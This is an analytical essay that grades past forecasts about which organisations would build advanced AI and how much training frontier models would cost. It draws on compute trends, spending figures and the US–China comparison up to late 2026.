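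Paul Christiano disagreed in a guest contribution to *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on the book. He thought a small group with a technical lead would normally sell or lease its technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. He expected larger groups to then overtake it. To outcompete the rest of the world, a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive. Even then, it would have the equivalent of a $10 trillion budget, roughly an eighth of world output at the time.

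Christiano described the AI business well. OpenAI and Anthropic both began as small groups and sold access to their models instead of hoarding them. Larger groups didn't simply overtake them, but both took billions of dollars from much larger companies, OpenAI from Microsoft and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. The remaining dispute is whether a later, more capable system would give its owner a reason to stop selling access.

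### What Washington's advisers expected

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the White House in October 2016, predicted that "the private sector will be the main engine of progress on AI". Government would fund basic research, which firms neglect because they bear the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. The Council cited studies suggesting that spending on research and development was only a quarter to a half of the level best for economic growth. The US government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the Council issued a companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), to guide such spending.

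The forecast about the private sector was correct. The argument about basic research looks half right, as the transformer illustrates. Google paid for the research behind it and published the results, although the Council had thought firms unlikely to invest in work of such broad benefit. But OpenAI then used the design to build its GPT models and reached the public before Google did, which is the kind of loss that makes firms reluctant to pay for open research.

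The Council also warned that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and progress harder for outsiders to follow. Laboratories did become more secretive. Stanford HAI reports that in 2025 developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models and made it open source for only four. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had their code withheld.

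The Council had asked researchers how officials could recognise that general AI was approaching. Some said narrow systems would gradually cover broader tasks, and gave the example of a robot that could do all the housework. Others expected one method to replace several separate ones. A third group pointed to transfer learning, in which a system trained to translate English into Spanish might apply what it had learned to writing poetry in Russian. Language models had shown the last two signs by 2023. No government responded by taking over a laboratory, which is some evidence against Bostrom's view, though most officials probably didn't think superintelligence was close.

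JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, wrote *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) after the Department of Defense asked whether general AI was near. One of its findings was that, increasingly, only large organisations with big labelled datasets and large clusters of graphics chips could do cutting-edge research. This was a better forecast than most AI specialists made, because the reason it gave became stronger over time. The chips mattered even more than JASON suggested, though labelled data mattered less, since language models learn mainly from unlabelled text.

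But JASON saw no sign of a revolution in general AI to match the one in deep learning, and advised the Department, one of the few public bodies rich enough to compete, to keep its spending on general AI "modest". The advice comes one page after the finding about large organisations, but nobody seems to have considered that those with the chips might produce the general systems.

### A non-profit to balance Google

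OpenAI's founders worried that advanced AI would have a single private owner. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, later made public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote that if people were going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. When OpenAI launched that December, it argued in its announcement that the world would need a leading laboratory able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. OpenAI would be a non-profit with no need to earn a return, and it would encourage its researchers to publish.

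The forecast that a new laboratory could compete with Google came true, though OpenAI's founders helped make it happen. They were wrong that a non-profit free of commercial pressure could remain among the leading developers. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 because it needed far more money than donors would give, and by then it was already withholding some of its work. After a reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit kept the right to appoint the company's board but held only about a quarter of the shares.

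OpenAI's founders had wanted to avoid commercial pressure altogether, and they did not manage to. Its defenders can say that the non-profit still has legal control, and that a purely commercial company might have behaved worse. Others also copied the idea of a counterweight, each time adding another company to the race. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a laboratory more concerned with safety, and Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a rival to both OpenAI and Google.

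In 2017 it was unclear which kind of organisation would lead the development of advanced AI. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, searched that year for every project trying to build artificial general intelligence and found 45. The three largest were DeepMind, a company; OpenAI, a non-profit; and the Human Brain Project, a publicly funded academic consortium. Most of the others were small, and few had military connections.

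Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the count in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and found 72 projects, including many that the first survey had missed. They treated this total as a minimum. They also noticed that most of the corporate projects did not list profit among their goals, though profit was presumably a goal for many of them.

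Counting projects is a poor way to predict who will win, because a professor with two students counts as much as DeepMind. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2019), the economist Wim Naudé argued that only the most competitive teams would enter the race, because the research is expensive and a team's chance of building the first super-AI is tiny. For example, if the prize were worth $100 billion and a team had a 1% chance of winning it, entering would make sense only if it cost less than $1 billion.

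Naudé was right that cost would keep most people out. But in his model the winner takes everything, whereas companies have found that they can earn billions from systems far short of a super-AI. This made it worthwhile for more companies to enter, including several with little chance of finishing first.

### Would China overtake the United States?

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan for the country to keep pace with the world's leaders in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs and lead the world in some areas by 2025, and become the main global centre of AI innovation by 2030. These were goals, so they only partly count as forecasts, but many people abroad read them as a timetable.

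That November, Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, told a conference in Washington that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, surpass it by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. He complained that the United States had no comparable plan and was turning away talented foreigners.

Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born investor who had run Google's business in China, gave a fuller argument in *AI Superpowers* (2018). He thought Western researchers had already made the great discovery, deep learning, and that the next stage would be applying it. That would require plenty of data, hard-working entrepreneurs, competent engineers and a helpful government. Lee believed China had all four, and its people produced enormous amounts of data by paying for nearly everything with their phones. He estimated how China and the United States compared in four kinds of AI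 and how they would compare five years later.

| Kind of AI | China to US, 2018 | Lee's forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet services, such as recommendations | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| Business uses, such as deciding on loans | 10–90 | 30–70 |
| Perception, such as recognising faces | 60–40 | 80–20 |
| Autonomous machines, such as driverless cars | 10–90 | 50–50 |

The ratios are too vague to grade because Lee didn't say what they measured. None of the four rows describes a general language model, the product that dominated AI in 2023.

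Lee's broader argument was partly right. Chinese entrepreneurs did build systems close to the best, as he expected. But discovery was not over, and data from phone payments gave China little advantage because the most important training material was text from the open internet. Lee and Kelly both wrongly expected the winner to be whoever had the most users to learn from. Lee did acknowledge that another breakthrough on the scale of deep learning could upset his forecast, and he thought Google was the company most likely to make it. His own AI company, 01.AI, stopped training the largest models in early 2025.

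How far China is behind depends on what one measures.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Share of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 | not the leader in total citations | 41 |
| Share of computing power in a 2025 sample of AI supercomputers | about 75% | about 15% |
| Strongest models in November 2026 | Google, Anthropic, OpenAI | none of the top three |
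| Strongest open-weight models in late 2026 | behind | ahead |

The model and paper counts come from Stanford HAI. The supercomputer shares come from a study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues that covers only a fraction of the world's supercomputers. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese, Raschka's three-month estimate is also a reasonable estimate of how far China trails the leading models. However, it compares only released models, and a laboratory can have stronger ones it hasn't released.

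Schmidt's forecast for 2025 was therefore wrong. His forecast for 2020 was also wrong, because no Chinese laboratory had anything like GPT-3 that year. China did meet its own less ambitious target of leading in some areas by 2025. Both forecasts for 2030 are unresolved.

Schmidt was right to worry about foreign talent. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. American companies kept their lead anyway, which suggests that compute and the people already there mattered more than new arrivals. Schmidt's warning may have helped prevent the outcome he predicted. He later chaired a national commission on AI that urged tighter controls on chip-making technology, and in October 2022 the US government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

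The Chinese state did not pick the leading developers very well either. In 2017 it named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech company iFlytek as its national champions, each for a particular use of AI. Alibaba became a leading developer of general models, but so did two companies outside the original plan: DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot, a start-up founded in 2023.

### The outcome in numbers

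Universities produced most of the notable machine-learning models until 2014, according to Stanford's AI Index. The table gives the counts for later years, as reported in each year's edition.

| Year | Companies alone | Universities alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 32 | 3 |
| 2023 | 51 | 15 |
| 2025 | 87 | 1 |

Companies and universities jointly produced another 21 models in 2023 and five in 2025. Companies' share was nearly 90% in 2024 and 91.6% in 2025. Counts for different years are not strictly comparable because Epoch AI, which keeps the list, is still adding old models to it.

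The list also depends on human judgment about what is notable. Stanford HAI credits Google with 191 notable models from 2014 to 2025, Meta with 86 and OpenAI with 59. Anthropic has 13, two fewer than MIT, though few people would say MIT has built a stronger model. The counts show which kind of organisation builds notable models, but not which organisation builds the most capable ones.

Computing power has also shifted toward companies. In the study by Pilz and colleagues, companies owned about 40% of the computing power of AI supercomputers in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022, so universities and governments could have bought more chips every year and still ended up with a smaller share.

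Researchers moved to industry, where the computing power was. In 2011, about 41% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry and about the same share went to academia. By 2022, about 71% went to industry and 20% to academia. This may be changing. A summary of Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* says that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that the new graduates took academic jobs, which it calls a notable reversal. More graduates staying at universities will help with teaching and small experiments, but their departments will still lack data centres.

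### Why universities fell behind

When JASON's advisers met in 2016, a university department could still buy a fast machine for AI with an ordinary grant. The advisers' example was a cluster of eight graphics chips, which ran AlexNet 190 times as fast as a good server processor. Within a few years, the leading training runs needed thousands of such chips, more than any department could afford.

Companies could also use the income from one model to pay for another. A professor who trains a good model gets papers and perhaps another grant, but neither grows with the number of people who use the model.

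Universities had trouble with staffing as well as money. A large training run needs engineers who will spend months keeping machines working and cleaning data, while a doctoral student needs results for a thesis. Companies could hire hundreds of people for a single project. They could also hire the professors, and in 2015 Uber hired about 40 people from one robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University.

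The language model BLOOM shows both what public money and goodwill could achieve and their limits. More than a thousand researchers, organised by the company Hugging Face, trained it on a French public supercomputer and released it in 2022. It had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, but it came out two years later and generally performed worse. It had no successor of comparable ambition, while OpenAI released GPT-4 eight months after BLOOM.

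| Forecast | Who made it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Companies will sell general-purpose AI as a cloud service | Kelly, 2014 | Hit |
| Two or three providers will dominate | Kelly, 2014 | Partial hit |
| They will dominate because use makes an AI smarter | Kelly, 2014 | Miss |
| Google's main product will be AI by 2024 | Kelly, 2014 | Miss |
| Governments will try to nationalise projects close to superintelligence | Bostrom, 2014 | Unresolved |
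| A non-profit free of commercial pressure can stay at the front | OpenAI's founders, 2015 | Miss |
| The private sector will be the main engine of progress | National Science and Technology Council, 2016 | Hit |
| Only large organisations will be able to do cutting-edge research | JASON, 2017 | Hit |
| China will be better than the United States at AI by 2025 | Schmidt, 2017 | Miss |
| China will dominate the industry by 2030 | Schmidt, 2017 | Unresolved |
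| Data and entrepreneurs will matter more than new discoveries | Lee, 2018 | Partial hit |

JASON's forecast is a hit only for building the most capable systems. People at universities went on producing ideas that the companies needed.

### What universities and states still contributed

In 2022 researchers at Stanford published FlashAttention, a way of arranging a transformer's calculations so that a chip spends less time moving numbers in and out of memory. It gives the same answers faster, and companies soon adopted it. University research contributed even more to image generators. In 2020 researchers at Berkeley showed that a network could produce excellent pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A group in Munich then reduced the computation enough for the method to run on a home computer.

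Smaller organisations can still build good models if they don't aim to build the best. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. It has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but does about as well on several tests. The institute did this largely by choosing and cleaning its training data carefully.

States have mostly acted as customers, regulators and funders. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) reports that the US military was already using AI in Iraq and Syria to identify targets faster. Google supplied some of the technology for that work until its employees protested. A few governments have trained models themselves. In 2023, a state research institute in Abu Dhabi briefly had the top-ranked open-weight model, Falcon, before companies overtook it.

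The public investment that matters most to AI today is the Taiwanese government's funding of TSMC, which had nothing to do with AI at the time. The government put up nearly half the money to start the company in 1987. Stanford HAI points out that TSMC now makes almost every leading AI chip, including those that Nvidia and Google design.

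## How much it would cost

Universities fell behind mainly because they couldn't pay for the largest training runs. Few forecasters of the 2010s put a price on advanced AI, and those who did were often pricing different things. Their estimates ranged from $1,000 for a computer as powerful as a brain to $200 billion for a single government experiment.

### What the price includes

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimate that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $800 million to buy. But OpenAI could use the same machines for other work afterwards. The estimate falls to $40 million if one counts only the value the machines lost during the training run, plus the electricity. Either figure could be wrong by a factor of three or four.

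A company's yearly budget is larger than the cost of training its released models, because it also covers experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs for released models. Running the models for users is an additional cost that grows with the number of users.

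A 2015 prediction that training a leading model would cost tens of millions of dollars could have been right about GPT-4, and so could a prediction that a leading laboratory would need billions a year.

### A brain for $1,000

The lowest forecasts concerned the price of hardware. In a 1998 essay, Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about 10^9 instructions a second to detect edges and movement as well as the retina does. The brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, so he estimated roughly 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. He expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. Ray Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was a hundred times higher, at 10^16 calculations a second, and in 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by around 2020.

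Moravec's hardware forecast was about right. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the RTX 5080 graphics card at $999. It does about 5.6 × 10^13 operations a second at ordinary precision and more than 10^14 at the lower precision common in AI. Kurzweil's figure is still about a hundred times what that price buys.

Matching a brain is too vague a standard for grading Moravec's machine, because nobody knows how much calculation the brain does. Carey's 2018 guest post for AI Impacts, *Interpreting AI compute trends*, cites estimates from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations a second, with a median of 10^18.

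Like Yudkowsky's guess about a desktop computer, these forecasts cover the computing needed to run a mind but not to train one. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. A machine doing 10^14 operations a second would need about 160,000 years to complete it.

### From one billion dollars to billions a year

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its backers pledged $1 billion. OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Emails it published in 2024, in response to Elon Musk's lawsuit, show that the sum was partly chosen for effect. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them that this would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, suggested announcing $1 billion, and offered to cover whatever other donors didn't give.

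Donors eventually gave OpenAI's non-profit roughly $135 million. That was plenty at first, since OpenAI spent only about $8 million on cloud computing in 2017. But its leaders later said they had realised early that year that they would need billions of dollars a year. Musk agreed in a private email of December 2018, writing that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately.

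OpenAI said publicly in March 2019, when it announced its for-profit arm, that it would have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. Microsoft put in the first billion that July. The forecast was correct, and by 2024 OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on research computing alone. But Musk was too pessimistic in saying that the money was needed "immediately". GPT-3, which made OpenAI a leader in language models, came out eighteen months after his email and probably cost about $5 million to $12 million to train.

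### A doubling every 3.4 months

OpenAI had a reason to expect large bills. In May 2018, OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which estimated how much calculation went into the best-known training runs since AlexNet. Its unit was the petaflop/s-day, the work of a computer that does 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. For AlexNet, the sum was

2 graphics cards × 0.00158 petaflop/s each × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

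The last number is the share of a card's top speed that the researchers assumed training used. Counting the operations for each photograph gave almost the same answer.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero took 1,860 petaflop/s-days of computation to train in 2017, about 300,000 times as much as AlexNet in 2012. That is 18 doublings in five years, or one every 3.4 months, whereas before 2012 the doubling time had been about two years. Chips improved after 2012, but most of the growth came from researchers paying to use more of them at once. Between 2012 and 2014 most leading results needed one to eight graphics cards, and by 2016 the large ones needed up to a hundred.

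OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years if there was enough money to be made, and that it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop in the short term. Carey quotes Brockman making a stronger prediction to a committee of the US House of Representatives, that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years using only proven hardware.

Nine more years at that rate would have been an extraordinary amount of growth:

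108 months ÷ 3.4 ≈ 32 doublings, or about 3.6 billion times as much compute

108 months ÷ 6 = 18 doublings, or about 260,000 times as much

The second line uses the slower six-month doubling that 1a3orn reports for 2012 to 2020. The table compares both rates with what happened, using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and the figure above for Grok 4.

| System | Date | Operations | Multiple of AlphaGo Zero | Multiple if doubling every 3.4 months | Multiple if doubling every 6 months |
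|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2 | 560 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 130 | 570,000 | 1,800 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 3,100 | 170 million | 46,000 |

Brockman's forecast was far off. Five years of growth at the old rate would have increased compute about 200,000-fold by mid-2023, when GPT-4's training run was the largest known.

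Companies now publish much less about their training, so larger runs than Grok 4's may well exist. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) describes a trend in which the training compute of the largest language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Multiplying GPT-3's compute by 10,000 gives 3 × 10^27 operations, about 20,000 times AlphaGo Zero's. Even that would be less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute that the 3.4-month doubling implied for October 2026.

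### Carey's limit

Within weeks of OpenAI's analysis, Ryan Carey asked when the largest experiment would cost more than anyone could pay. To answer, he had to make three assumptions.

He assumed that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. He also assumed that compute would keep growing tenfold about every year, while computing would become ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years. Under these assumptions, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

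His last assumption was a maximum budget. For a company he chose $20 billion, roughly what Amazon and Google each spent on all their research and development in a year. For the US government he chose $200 billion, or 1% of national output, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. The time left is then

years left = log10(maximum budget ÷ present cost) × years per tenfold rise

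For a company, $20 billion is 2,000 times $10 million, or 3.3 tenfold rises, so the money would run out after about 3.5 to 4.5 years. The government could continue for five or six. If new chips made computing a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could last another three or four years, so Carey gave it 3.5 to 10 years in all. (He made a small slip in converting the growth rate, which puts his dates a few months too late.)

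Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, and it ended long before anyone reached the spending limits he had estimated, as he had said it might. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million, a fortieth of what he thought a company could afford.

He underestimated how much private money would go into AI as a whole. Anthropic did not exist when he wrote, but Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. That is almost $40 billion a year, twice his limit for a company, though it covers far more than one experiment.

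Carey also calculated how much compute it would take to simulate a brain through an eighteen-year childhood. At the median estimate of 10^18 operations a second, the total is about 5.7 × 10^26 operations, almost exactly what it took to train Grok 4. He expected the largest experiment to exceed this amount within 3.5 years if the trend held, but it took about seven.

He thought this much compute might be enough for an AI with an adult's range of abilities if it learned as efficiently as a person. Grok 4 can't do everything an eighteen-year-old can, so either it learns less efficiently or the brain does more calculation than the median estimate. By Moravec's low estimate, AlphaGo Zero had already used about nine childhoods' worth of compute to learn one board game, which makes efficiency look even more important.

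### The stall and the Georgetown report

By April 2021 the slowdown was visible. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, estimated the compute used by the largest recent projects and found that it had doubled less than once since 2018, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Returning to the trend would have required a training run about 100 times as large as GPT-3's, costing $200 million to $1.5 billion.

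Readers questioned Lyzhov's figure for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. An earlier estimate was about twelve times as high and would have put the trend roughly on track. Lyzhov replied that the earlier estimate came from misreading DeepMind's announcement to mean that hundreds of versions of the program had all trained for the full two weeks. Another reader thought Lyzhov's own estimate was more than three times too high because he had confused single chips with boards that hold several. That correction would make the stall look worse.

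The stall was real but temporary. One commenter relayed Gwern's suggestion that a chip shortage had partly caused it. Another asked who would pay for larger training runs before AI had earned anything, which was a good question in 2021. After ChatGPT, customers and investors were willing to pay for them.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a Georgetown University report with the same title as OpenAI's, found that growth had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. This seems to contradict Lyzhov's finding because the two used different baselines. Lyzhov compared new systems with AlphaGo Zero, while Lohn and Musser compared them with a line fitted to many systems, and AlphaGo Zero was far above that line. The line reached 20,000 petaflop/s-days when OpenAI released GPT-3. At one doubling every 3.4 months, it would have been at about 36 petaflop/s-days in October 2017,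 a fiftieth of what AlphaGo Zero used.

The accuracy of the six-month doubling also depends on the starting point. Nine years of doubling at that rate from AlphaGo Zero gives far more compute than any known training run has used. Starting from the trend line instead gives about 8 × 10^26 operations by October 2026, which is close to what Grok 4 used. The 3.4-month doubling is too fast from either starting point.

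Lohn and Musser then priced the old trend at the rates that Google charged for renting its AI chips.

| Date on the old trend | The largest training run would cost as much as |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) |
| May 2023 | The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) |
| October 2024 | A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy ($450 billion) |
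| June 2026 | The entire annual output of the United States |

Even if the price of computing halved every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at most, if it hadn't already. They expected problems with cost, chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating so many chips.

They were right that compute could not keep growing at the same rate, but wrong to conclude that progress would depend more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on more compute. They advised the US government to concentrate on attracting talented researchers instead of simply outspending its rivals on computing power. Compute still had room to grow a great deal. According to Epoch AI, training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

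### What the runs cost

Spending has risen more slowly than compute because chips have improved. Epoch AI reports that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. If compute grows fivefold in a year, spending therefore has to grow about 3.4-fold (5 ÷ 1.49), which is close to the 3.5-fold yearly rise in training costs that Epoch reports.

Other measurements show slower growth. Cottier and colleagues found that costs rose by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2023, and expected the largest run to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. They estimated that AlphaGo Zero's final run cost $600,000, a small fraction of Carey's figure, partly because his included experiments. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive known run cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's, which is a doubling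 every year. This could be too low, because companies may not have revealed their most expensive runs.

Even Epoch AI's $490 million figure for Grok 4 rests on vague public statements by xAI. Epoch AI multiplied an estimated 246 million hours of use of Nvidia H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. It got the same figure by estimating the cost of owning and powering the chips. Both methods use the same estimate of chip hours, so their agreement doesn't show that this estimate is right.

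The best guess in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) came close to this figure. It put the most expensive run of 2025 at $380 million, with a 90% chance of a figure between $55 million and $1.5 billion, and Grok 4 was well inside that range. This estimate, which corrected for known biases and relied partly on intuition, was much more accurate than the line the study fitted to 25 large systems. The line implied that such a run would cost only $80 million by 2030, but GPT-4, which came out six weeks after the study, had already cost half that.

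Spending more money isn't enough to produce the best model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the first stage of Grok 4's training used more data than any earlier model's, but testers didn't find Grok 4 much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

### DeepSeek and the case for cheap AI

People who expected advanced AI to be cheap seemed to get their evidence in the winter of 2024–25. In December, DeepSeek published a report on its model V3, which performed about as well as the leading American models of a few months earlier. The reported training cost was

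2.788 million chip hours × $2 an hour = $5.6 million

In January DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model it built on V3. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of training R1 at $294,000.

The $5.6 million is believable as the cost of the final training run alone, at an assumed rental price. DeepSeek's report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Denain and Wu found that final runs took about 10% of research computing at OpenAI, and 12% and 23% at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. If DeepSeek's share was in the same range, its research computing cost roughly $25 million to $58 million. That is still very little by American standards, though it doesn't include salaries.

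DeepSeek was also following other companies, which is cheaper than going first. A follower can read published research, train on a leading model's answers, or avoid paying to find out whether something is possible. Denain and Wu expected followers to need fewer experiments and so to spend a larger share of their budgets on final runs. MiniMax fits that expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to show whether the expectation is right.

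Trying out a new idea can be cheap. OpenAI calculated that training the original transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero used. A university could have afforded to train the original, but not the later models that made the transformer famous.

The best evidence for the view that AI would be cheap is the falling price of using a model. Epoch AI found that the price of the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. For particular levels of ability, it estimates that the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Predictions that a given ability would become cheap soon after it first appeared were right.

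Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that the leading companies' total spending keeps rising despite these savings, because use has grown faster than costs have fallen. Companies also tend to put savings into training a better model, since their rivals can do the same.

| Forecast | Who made it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap computers will do 10^14 instructions a second in the 2020s | Moravec, 1998 | Hit |
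| $1,000 will buy 10^16 calculations a second by around 2020 | Kurzweil, 2005 | Miss |
| Compute for the largest runs will keep growing as fast for five more years | Brockman, 2018 | Miss |
| That growth will become unaffordable within ten years | Carey, 2018 | Hit |
| OpenAI will have to invest billions of dollars in the coming years | OpenAI, 2019 | Hit |
| The old trend will break by 2025, and progress will depend less on adding compute | Lohn and Musser, 2022 | Partial hit |
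| The largest run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 | Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | Unresolved |

### Spending in 2026

Spending in 2026 far exceeds any sum that OpenAI's founders discussed in public. They pledged $1 billion, which Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, spends on computing in about nine days. The Human Brain Project received less over its ten years than Anthropic now spends on computing in a week.

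Most of the spending is still to come. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that by early November, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic had agreed to $895.4 billion in purchases and leases. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments for computing. A week later Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026.

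Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for that quarter and a return to an operating loss. Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the first year's payments, so the company has to keep growing or borrowing.

OpenAI plans to spend a similar amount. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a presentation that put the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at about $856 billion between 2026 and 2030. In February, OpenAI had given investors a figure of about $600 billion, though that may not have covered the same things. The company expected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. Its partners are paying for much of the construction.

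Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs $38 billion to build and equip. Axios expected the largest cloud companies to spend nearly $700 billion on AI facilities and equipment in 2026.

In 2018, OpenAI said the absolute limits on AI spending were far away, because the world spent about $1 trillion a year on all computer hardware. Epoch AI now says capital spending on AI alone is approaching $1 trillion a year.

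Carey's question therefore applies again, to chips as well as money. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, while the compute for leading training runs grows fivefold a year. Unless the runs last longer, the share of new chips that a single run needs doubles every year. Epoch AI thinks both trends could continue until 2030, when the largest run would need about sixteen times its present share.

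## Which ways of reasoning predicted best

The grades below are for eleven views about advanced AI. A dash means nobody who held the view made a clear enough forecast on that question to grade.

| View | Who | How | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in surveys | Unresolved | Too vague | Too vague |
| A small team with a new idea (Yudkowsky) | Miss for his own team, otherwise unresolved | Miss | Unresolved |
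| Slow accumulation (Hanson) | Partial hit on sharing between builders | Miss on hand-entered knowledge | Hit on hardware |
| Copying a whole brain (Markram, Hanson) | – | Miss for 2023, otherwise unresolved | – |
| Programming the cortex's method (Hawkins, Kurzweil) | – | Partial hit for Hawkins, miss for Kurzweil | Miss for Kurzweil |
| Larger neural networks (Baidu's team, Sutton, LeCun, Legg) | – | Hit, but only partial for LeCun | Miss for Legg |
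| Deep learning needs something more (Marcus, Chollet, DARPA, Hanson) | – | Hit on the networks of the day, miss on larger ones | Miss on the price of data and on a bust |
| A few large companies (Kelly, JASON, the White House's council) | Hit | Miss on learning from users | Hit on the scale needed |
| Governments, or China (Bostrom, Schmidt, Lee) | Miss for China by 2025, otherwise unresolved | Partial hit | – |
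| A non-profit (OpenAI's founders) | Miss | – | Hit from 2019 |
| Growth in computing (Moravec, Brockman, Carey) | – | – | Hit for Moravec and Carey, miss for Brockman |

No view was right on all three questions. People who thought hardest about method seldom said who would build the system, and people who picked the right kind of builder were often wrong about how it would learn. How each person arrived at a forecast may explain the results better than who made it, since Hanson appears in three rows with results ranging from hit to miss.

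### Extending a measured trend

Baidu's researchers measured how errors fell as datasets grew, and expected the trend to continue. Brockman expected the same of the trend in OpenAI's measurements of compute. Baidu's forecast held and Brockman's failed, although both extrapolated in much the same way.

The difference lies in what each line described. Baidu's showed the result to expect from a given amount of data, regardless of who paid for it. Brockman's showed how much people had chosen to spend, so it could continue only while somebody kept raising the budget. Carey made a correct prediction by starting from Brockman's line and asking what was driving it and when that would run out.

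The essay *Futurism's Track Record* recommends models like Carey's, even to people who don't believe the results, because critics can criticize and update one part at a time. A reader who thought Carey's maximum budget was too low could change that number and keep the rest of the model.

Trend forecasts also go wrong when the forecaster overstates the current rate and then assumes it will accelerate. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year. In the United States it had been rising by about 0.2 years a year.

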